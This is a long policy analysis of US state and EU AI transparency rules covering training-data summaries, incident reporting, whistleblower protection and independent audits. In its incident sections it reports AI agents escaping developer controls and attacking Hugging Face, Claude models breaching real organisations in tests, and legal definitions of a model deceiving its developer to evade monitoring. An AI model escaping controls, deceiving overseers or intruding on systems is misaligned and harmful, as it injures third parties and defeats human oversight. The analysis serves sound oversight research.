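Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 as an ingredient label. (The organisation Rashkovich works for filed a brief against xAI.) In their best example, researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early image generator. The researchers found it because they could search the dataset itself, which a high-level summary would not have let them do. The example shows why outsiders need access to data, but it does little to support the law as written.

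### Why nobody outside can check

Nearly half the food labels that the FDA sampled in 1994 were wrong about vitamins, even though a laboratory can check a label by buying the product and testing it. Someone who buys access to an AI model cannot check a summary of its training data in the same way.

Querying a model can produce clues about its training data. If it reproduces a long passage from an unpublished letter, the developer probably trained it on that letter. A tester with access to the model's word probabilities can also compare those for a known text with those for similar texts that were not in the training data. But a model can learn from a book without reproducing it, so a failed attempt to extract the book doesn't show that the book was absent from the training data. A reproduced passage can also mislead, since researchers cited by Shen and colleagues found that models can reproduce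 passages they were not trained on by combining fragments from elsewhere.

Suppose a test flags 60% of the books a developer used and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the developer used one book in ten, then out of 1,000 books the test flags 60 of the 100 that the developer used and 45 of the 900 that it did not. A flagged book therefore has a 57% chance of having been in the training data. That may justify a letter from a lawyer, but it is poor proof that the developer used the book.

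Some facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or whether the company paid its data workers what it claims. Only records, or complaints from people who know the truth, can establish these facts.

Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of description from three kinds of access. A developer can describe the data or how it obtained them. Membership access lets an outsider submit a document and learn whether the dataset contains it, subset access provides part of the data, and full access provides all of them. The table shows the least disclosure that could answer some common questions.

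| Question | Minimum disclosure | What checking the answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data include personal information? | Description of the data | Access to the data, or complaints when a model reveals such information |
| Did the developer license what it used? | Description of how it obtained the data | Complaints from data owners |
| Did the developer use my novel? | Membership access | Access to the actual training data |
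| Do the data represent the population fairly? | A large random sample, or full access | Evidence that the sample is random and the developer really used it |

AB 2013 and the EU template require only descriptions of training data, so neither would let the novelist find out whether her novel is in it. A service that checked for particular works would also need to define a match. A search for identical wording would miss a translation of her novel, and perhaps a copy full of typing errors.

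Authors can plant a unique phrase in a text before publishing it, then test later models for traces of the phrase as evidence that the text was used in training. This works only for future publications, and a developer might filter the phrase out. Developers could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their data before training and later prove that they used nothing else. Such proofs still need a lot of research, and a small change in wording alters a fingerprint even if the meaning stays the same.

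### Possible remedies

California could adopt a standard template with little extra work for developers, since many have already completed the EU's. Shen and colleagues also recommend a single website for all the summaries. The Dublin researchers found some summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page. If the site also listed every model that needs a summary, anyone could see which summaries were missing.

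But the EU's experience suggests that a template mostly gets companies to fill in a form rather than disclose useful detail. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for accepting broad ranges where the group had proposed precise figures. The danger for rights holders is that a company can fill in every box with broad answers and claim to have complied. The AI Office could act on the missing lists of websites, however, because it can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly. It could reject a summary that omits the list, and would not need to see any training data to do so.

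Confidential access would let the regulator compare a summary with the data behind it. The AI Office can already request information and evaluate models, so the main drawbacks would be the need for skilled staff and the risk of leaks. Checking the data would catch some false summaries but would not answer the novelist's question. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work or settle copyright disputes, and rights holders must prove their own cases.

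The regulator could run a service that tells verified owners of a work whether it is in a company's training data. Limiting the service to owners would stop competitors from using it to map the whole dataset. But an owner who learned that their work was included would have evidence for a lawsuit, so the developer would again have a reason to resist. Confidential disclosure is safer for a company largely because it keeps useful facts from people with claims against it.

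Lawmakers could instead protect companies from the legal consequences of honest summaries. The mildest version would stop plaintiffs from using a summary as evidence. This would reassure developers only slightly, because an author who knows whom to sue can look for other proof. In one case against OpenAI, for example, a federal court let data owners inspect the training data. Full immunity for anything disclosed would make honest disclosure safe for companies, but it would take away rights holders' claims to compensation. By contrast, a regulator that offers leniency for self-reporting, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, gives up a fine that would have gone to the state.

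A court ruling could change this bargain. American law allows fair use of copyrighted work without payment. If judges decide that training is fair use, developers will have less to fear from disclosure, at least under copyright law. Authors will also have less use for disclosure, because even proof that a company had used their books would not give them a claim.

A legislature could also have courts presume that a developer used a work unless the developer had published a proper summary or could show that it had not used the work. Withholding a summary would then no longer protect a company from copyright claims, whatever the size of the fine. But developers with poor records, especially small ones, might have to pay for books they never used.

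Licensing reduces the liability itself, since a developer that has paid for an archive has little reason to hide it. The European Parliament has called for measures to make voluntary licensing easier, according to the European Commission's (2026) reply to Parliament's resolution on copyright and generative AI. Developers would have to pay the fees, and they would probably negotiate with large publishers first. A novelist without a large publisher could still receive neither a payment nor an answer.

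## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A missing incident report is harder to notice than a missing training-data summary, because often only the company knows that anything happened. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require frontier developers to report certain incidents. Whether they do so depends on which incidents count, what a company loses by reporting, and whether its employees would speak up if it stayed silent.

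### What developers must report, and when

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, any of these events counts:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
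- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | If death or serious injury is imminent | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | OES | 15 days | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
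| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | January 2027 |
| Illinois | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | Legal duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

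New York and Illinois also make it harder for developers to delay the start of the reporting period. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same reasonable-belief test. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating.

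The EU's deadlines for reporting AI incidents depend on the type of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines apply to models. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains a separate duty under the AI Act for providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to national market surveillance authorities.

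California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine.

It is also unclear what California would do with a report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. New York's office can at least write rules requiring more information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so companies risk less by being candid, but journalists and rivals see only anonymised yearly totals.

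### Serious events that California leaves out

If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would have to tell OES only if the theft led to someone being hurt. An earlier version of the bill would have required a report whether or not the theft caused harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this sort of change among the bill's late amendments, which narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

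The threshold for reporting financial damage is $1 billion unless someone is injured, and a fall in share prices does not count towards that sum. If a developer lost control of a model that then destroyed $900 million of other companies' data, nobody would have to report it. An agent could also copy a million patients' records from a government health portal without triggering a report. Under the EU code, the same event could count as a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of fundamental rights.

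LawAI notes that the law leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. A model that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would be covered in principle, but if the attack killed 40 people and injured nobody else, the developer could argue that it fell below the threshold of more than 50 casualties.

Lawmakers had some reason to keep the definition narrow. Models misbehave constantly in tests, so a broader definition could produce thousands of reports, which a disaster agency with few AI specialists would struggle to sort. A death or a billion-dollar loss is also easier to recognise than a worrying tendency in a model. But deaths and losses on that scale are the least likely incidents to stay secret, because they attract police, insurers and journalists. California therefore mainly requires developers to report disasters that others would probably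 discover anyway, and few of the near misses that only the developer can see. The one exception is deception by a model, which can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

### The attacks of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. Soares reported that by 30 July OpenAI had publicly called it an unprecedented security incident.

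OES decided that California's reporting duty did not apply, which is unsurprising given the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion by any public account. The best argument for a report would have been that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. But OES would have needed evidence that the agents had used deception, rather than just got past a weak barrier, and that catastrophic risk was materially higher. New York's law was not yet in force, but its matching definition would probably have led to the same result.

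The EU's position is less clear. OpenAI had signed the code, and if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline that began on 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the models were experimental and not on the European market, or that the damage was not a "serious incident" under the Act. In any case, the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

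On 30 July Anthropic announced that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The tests dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, Reuters reported.

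At least three months passed between the earliest of those tests and the announcement. A company may find an old intrusion only when it rereads its logs, so the delay does not prove that Anthropic hid anything. A regulator would want to know when Anthropic first suspected a breach and when it told each victim, but Help Net Security's short account gives neither date. Without injuries or huge losses, California's reporting duty probably did not apply. Anthropic's status under the law was also unclear to outsiders, because in January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Whether the EU required a report depends on the same disputed points as in OpenAI's case.

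Shorter deadlines would not have brought much earlier warning of the Hugging Face attack, because even a 24-hour deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its agents. A developer that monitors its models badly can therefore report late without breaking the law. This is a good argument for OpenAI's own proposal that California require developers to monitor models for such conduct.

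### What aviation offers people who report

American aviation has a better method for learning about near misses. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier and had told their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead.

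Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA accounts of what went wrong through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it puts a report in a public database. In return, the reporter gets limited immunity. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, it can still record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the person must report within ten days, must have broken the rule inadvertently, and must have had no violation on record for the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and incompetence do not qualify.

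In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people report themselves only if the burden of reporting is no greater than the penalty they expect for staying silent. The aviation reporting system easily meets this condition because the FAA generally may not use a report against the person who wrote it, so reporting takes little more than time. A report also works as insurance against being caught, so even pilots who expect to escape notice have a reason to file one.

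In return, the FAA gives up some deterrence, because it cannot suspend the licence of a careless pilot who meets the conditions, even if the mistake could have killed people. With names removed, the reports may still show that a runway sign confuses pilots, but they are a poor guide to which airline trains its pilots badly. And because reporting is voluntary, an increase in reports may mean more mistakes or just more willingness to admit them.

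The aviation system would not work as well for frontier AI. A pilot can be anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed report would often identify the developer. The aviation system also waives the main penalty a pilot fears, whereas waiving a $1 million fine would do little for a developer that fears lawsuits and lost customers. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own count of its agents' escapes, so other developers may decide it is safer not to count theirs.

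California could offer developers limited protection for reporting near misses. A developer that promptly reported an escape in which nobody was hurt would not be fined for the escape, and the Attorney General could not use the report as evidence, though he could still use anything he found independently. The state would lose some cases it might have won, but it would learn about failures it now hears of only if the developer chooses to publish them. The protection should not cover deliberate violations or incidents with victims, which are also largely excluded in aviation.

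### Whom California protects

Aviation also benefits from reports by individuals, who may disclose problems that their employers would not. An AI developer's staff can similarly report the company, and a company that expects them to has less reason to hide an incident.

Suppose 30 people know about a hidden incident, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

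$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

That is slightly above 0.75, the chance of being caught at which the invented company in the earlier example began to comply. If half of the 30 are contractors who stay silent because the law does not protect them, the chance falls to about 0.54. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but excluding a large group of witnesses makes detection less likely.

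SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors. Early drafts would have covered them, along with directors and officers, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments replaced dozens of lines of the bill and restricted who could qualify and what they could report. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later said he could not recall the details. Outside evaluators that developers hire to test their models also get no protection from retaliation, as LawAI notes, although they may be the first to see a dangerous result.

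The law gives employees two levels of protection. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency or to a manager with authority over the matter, mainly because California already protected employees who report illegal conduct. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, gets SB 53's extra protection for warning about a danger that breaks no law. This group might be only a small safety team, or it might include everyone who works on information security, because this part of the act defines incidents more widely, to include theft of model weights that causes only financial loss. A court may have to decide, so an engineer may have to speak up without knowing whether she has the extra protection.

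The danger a whistleblower reports must also come from a catastrophic risk, so she needs reasonable cause to believe the harm could reach the law's high threshold. The statute protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", which can exist before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore seems to read the law too narrowly when it concludes that there is almost no protection before harm has occurred. But few engineers can estimate how many people an untested model might kill, and LawAI reasonably worries that the threshold will deter them from reporting.

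New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Employees there may still be better protected in some respects, because the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and applies to dangers to public health or safety without requiring more than 50 victims. Illinois will require large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels and will prohibit retaliation from January 2028, according to National Law Review (2026).

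California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update, and must share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing. This could fix problems faster than a state investigation would. But LawAI warns that a company may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and the law does not explicitly stop it from trying. Outside the company, an employee can call the Attorney General's hotline. State law protects the caller's identity during the initial review but does not guarantee anonymity afterwards. SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who goes to a journalist.

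If a company retaliates against a whistleblower, the state can fine it up to $10,000, one hundredth of the maximum for hiding an incident. The employee's own lawsuit is the more serious threat. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order protection for her while the case continues, and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, whereas LawAI says that a whistleblower could claim damages. Both may be right, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

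Employees may fear losing their shares as well as their jobs. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 does not mention threats to take away equity, but it forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. That ban should cover an agreement that punishes someone for writing to the Attorney General, but probably not one that punishes her for giving an interview.

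### An anonymous inbox in Brussels

Engineers, contractors and compliance staff with a professional connection to a model provider can use the EU's whistleblower tool, according to Help Net Security. They write in any official EU language through a secure inbox, which lets AI Office staff ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. This helps because anonymous letters are often too vague to act on without clarification. The AI Office's general complaints tool and its channel for companies that build on other providers' models both require people to identify themselves.

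Anonymity protects whistleblowers less when few people know what they reported. If only four engineers saw a failed test, their employer can question all four as soon as the Commission asks about it. The AI Office could protect them by requesting the same records from several developers, or by including the important question among routine ones, as long as the delay did not put anyone in danger. A contractor in San Francisco can presumably use the reporting inbox, but European employment protections may not help her in a California court.

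### Paying for tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, offers whistleblowers money as well as protection. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it has paid people whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its annual report to Congress for that year. Its largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

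Those payments show that insiders gave the SEC information it could use, but not how many would have come forward without an award. The best comparison comes from an older programme. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 14% of the cases outside health care but 41% of those in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that they encourage people to report fraud.

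California could not simply copy the SEC's whistleblower awards of 10 to 30 percent of the fine. A single violation of SB 53 brings a fine of at most $1 million, which is too small to meet the SEC's threshold for an award. If California dropped the threshold, the largest award would be $300,000, which may not compensate an AI researcher who risks her career and valuable shares. OpenAI could face an EU fine of up to about $600million, and the same percentages of that would give $60 million to $180 million. A state with low fines would need to pay a fixed sum or replace the whistleblower's lost income and equity.

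An employee of an AI company may already be able to use the SEC's whistleblower programme if the company misled its investors about safety. Private companies can commit securities fraud too. But the SEC protects investors, so it may have no case over a dangerous test that the company never mentioned to them or that would not have affected their decisions.

### Trade secrets and false reports

AI companies objected to broad whistleblower protections partly because an insider who reports a danger may reveal how a model works. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that covering too many people could lead to more unfair use of the protections. He wanted to protect the public without exposing trade secrets or drawing companies into disputes.

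The risk of exposing trade secrets is a reasonable objection to protecting every leak to the press, but a much weaker one to protecting confidential reports to a regulator. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and directs officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The risk also doesn't justify giving a contractor less protection than an employee who knows the same secret.

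False reports are a burden, mainly because they take up staff time. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Even the remaining tips far outnumbered the 47 whistleblowers it paid that year. A state office with a few AI specialists could not investigate that many reports, but it would probably receive far fewer because the rules cover only a handful of companies.

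Restricting protection to people in safety roles is a crude way to reduce that burden, because it excludes well-informed contractors along with people who have nothing useful to report. The SEC instead filters tips by quality. It pays only when a case succeeds, so a false accusation earns nothing. It can also reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, which partly addresses the concern that an insider might let a violation grow to collect a larger award. California's requirement of "reasonable cause to believe" already denies protection to someone who invents a danger, and the state could apply the same requirement to contractors.

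## Independent audits

An employee who reports a hidden failure at an AI company risks her career, whereas finding such failures is an auditor's job. Audits are therefore attractive to a government with few technical staff, since outside experts could do the inspecting. The best evidence on whether this works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator.

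### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced private environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules looked strict, but the factory chose and paid the auditor.

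Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, or roughly $480 at the time. Taking all the required measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably didn't take them all. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed up on them, but they lost.

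Duflo and colleagues tested four changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of measurement and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

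The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand that they might.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust in chimney smoke, and put 73% of them just below it. The engineers found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

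About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

In the year before the experiment, the regulator had penalized about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits by cutting off their water or electricity. The regulator was weak because it lacked reliable information about some 20,000 factories, and better audits supplied that information. The experiment gives much less reason to expect better audits to help a regulator that would not act on a truthful report.

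The new system did not persuade more factories to submit an audit. About 70% did so each year under either system, even though factories risked closure if they didn't. Some of the others had shut down or claimed an exemption. Changing auditors' incentives made the reports more truthful, but the regulator still had to pursue factories that sent nothing.

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell how much each change contributed, because they tested all four as a package. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the repeat checks. Without the checks, a better-paid auditor could still take bribes.

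### What carries over to AI

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest, since a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams using the same equipment could measure the same chimney days apart. There is no comparable standard for whether a model could deceive its developer or help someone make a weapon. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure even GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to work independently for long periods, so if two competent evaluators disagreed about it, neither result would prove the other wrong.

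Paying auditors for accuracy has the same problem because it requires a true value to compare their findings against. If a second team's opinion served as that value, auditors would earn more by guessing what that team would conclude, which would give them a reason to withhold an unusual but correct warning.

A second team could recheck some of an AI auditor's findings. It could use dated records to check whether a developer ran a promised test before release, which version of the model it tested, and whether it acted on the result. The team could also rerun an automated test on the same version with the same settings. Auditors' pay could depend on how accurately they reported such facts, while experts debated openly whether the model was safe enough to release. New York City's bias audits show a limit of rewarding accuracy, because auditors there can follow the prescribed calculation exactly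 and still reveal little about how an employer uses its software.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to draw from. Forty-two audit firms were working in Gujarat in the first year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and developers already pay for much of that testing. If only three evaluators qualified, each would expect to be assigned to every developer again soon, and might want other work from that developer in the meantime. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator after a bad report, but it would do less to keep evaluators independent of developers.

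### How paperwork can replace mitigation

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why an AI company might produce all the required documents and still do too little to prevent harm. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a business customer, and a regulator can punish the vendor for harm only if there is evidence. The argument has four steps:

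1. The vendor decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much to spend on mitigation, meaning measures that make harm less likely. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of openness, such as a certification requirement. Further openness costs money and makes the vendor easier to punish, so it stops exactly at the minimum.
2. The customer builds the system into its business and decides how closely to monitor it. Evidence of a fault is useful to the customer only if it can demand compensation or credibly threaten to leave. High switching costs weaken that threat, so the customer monitors less.
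3. With less monitoring, the regulator has less evidence, and the vendor faces a smaller expected penalty.
4. The vendor therefore spends less on mitigation, while its documents still meet the minimum standard.

Up to the point where no risk remains, the vendor chooses a level of mitigation

$$e = \frac{F}{k}\,(H + \Delta)$$

where *F* is the size of the penalty and *k* the cost of mitigation. *H* is the pressure from evidence that the required openness and the customer's monitoring produce, and Δ is the pressure from independent audits. The vendor has some control over *H* but none over Δ.

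In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and *F* divided by *k* is 1. With high switching costs and no audit, mitigation (*H*) is about 0.23, so the chance of harm falls only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers the chance to 27%. An audit can lower it further. Even if the customer does no monitoring, the required openness contributes about 0.18 to *H*, so an audit that adds 0.42 brings *H* to 0.6 and eliminates the harm, whatever the switching costs.

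Burnat and Davidson make clear that these numbers are invented, and nobody has yet tested the model's predictions. The model also simplifies by assuming one vendor and one period, so the vendor has no rivals and no reputation to lose. It assumes that both sides know how large the risk is and that the customer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done. That last assumption fits frontier AI badly, because outsiders want audits largely to find out what a developer has done.

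Another assumption of the model is that the customer suffers from the harm. A bank would suffer if its AI system approved bad loans, but it has little reason to check whether the same system could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Making it easier for customers to switch would therefore do little about the most severe risks, which strengthens the case for independent audits.

But the model takes the strength of the audit as given, so it cannot show whether an auditor hired by the vendor would find anything. Burnat and Davidson warn that a captured or ceremonial audit adds little to Δ, and that audits can become proxy compliance. Gujarat's old system, for example, had certified auditors, scheduled visits and standard reports, but the regulator learned almost nothing it could use.

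### Who chooses the auditor, and who reads the report

Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but do not require them to undergo an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). California has instead passed laws about auditors.

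| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Developer | Developer may pay |
| What access the auditor has | Three scheduled visits a year | The same, plus surprise repeat checks by others | All materials reasonably necessary | Not specified |
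| Who receives the full report | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | Developer | Not specified |

In Illinois, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must assess every year whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on safety frameworks and model reports, and must examine its internal controls. The main standard for the audit is therefore the developer's own framework, even if the developer promises very little in it.

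Illinois lets auditors see unredacted documents and anything else they reasonably need. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer decides whom to hire the following year, so an auditor who reports a serious violation may lose the next contract, much as an honest auditor in Gujarat might have lost a factory's business. Illinois also does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor.

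The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but might not know there was a reason to sue. Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' full reports even under the old system. The act already exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so Illinois could require auditors to send theirs directly to the Attorney General.

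A missing audit will be easy to notice because Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. The fine for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each missed audit counted as one violation, a developer that skipped the audits for 2028, 2029 and 2030 would be fined at most $7 million. That might be cheaper than publishing a damaging report, although the missing audits would raise suspicion.

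The audit requirement could also influence federal law. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules in place of its own only if those rules require comparable independent audits. DLA Piper reports that Congress is considering audits in a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or fail to protect the information they see. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls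 it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding, but SB 813 doesn't require them to report their findings on particular companies. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. An early version applied its minimum standards to AI audits under any state law, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization. The two laws could help developers and officials identify competent auditors. They would do more if California also restored the compulsory audits that its lawmakers removed from SB 53.

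An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), told courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, though a plaintiff could have tried to rebut the presumption. This would have given developers a stronger reason to submit to outside review than the final law does, but also a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive, which seems safer while nobody knows how good the auditors will be.

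*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could watch a safety test as it happened and ask about an incident the same day, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct events from the company's records.

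The pledge is voluntary, so its value depends on terms that the companies can set or change. The Hugging Face investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Under similar terms, an embedded evaluator might see a great deal but be unable to report the most important part. The pledge would be more convincing if each company published its contract with the evaluators and let them take serious concerns to a regulator without the company's permission.

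### Cost, security and capture

A thorough audit of a frontier developer would be expensive, but few companies would have to pay for one. If an audit cost $5 million, a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1% of its annual revenue on it. OpenAI, whose annualised revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, would spend less than 0.025%. The supply of experts is a more serious constraint. Engineers who can judge whether a model's safeguards work could also build them or work for a regulator, so compulsory audits might leave fewer specialists for both jobs.

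Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that the technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet. That is largely fair, but Illinois's lawmakers still passed the bill, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They left about a year and a half to prepare. Firms are more likely to train auditors once they can expect paying clients, so waiting for a mature profession might mean waiting indefinitely. The first reports may still be superficial, and a clean one would not be strong evidence of safety.

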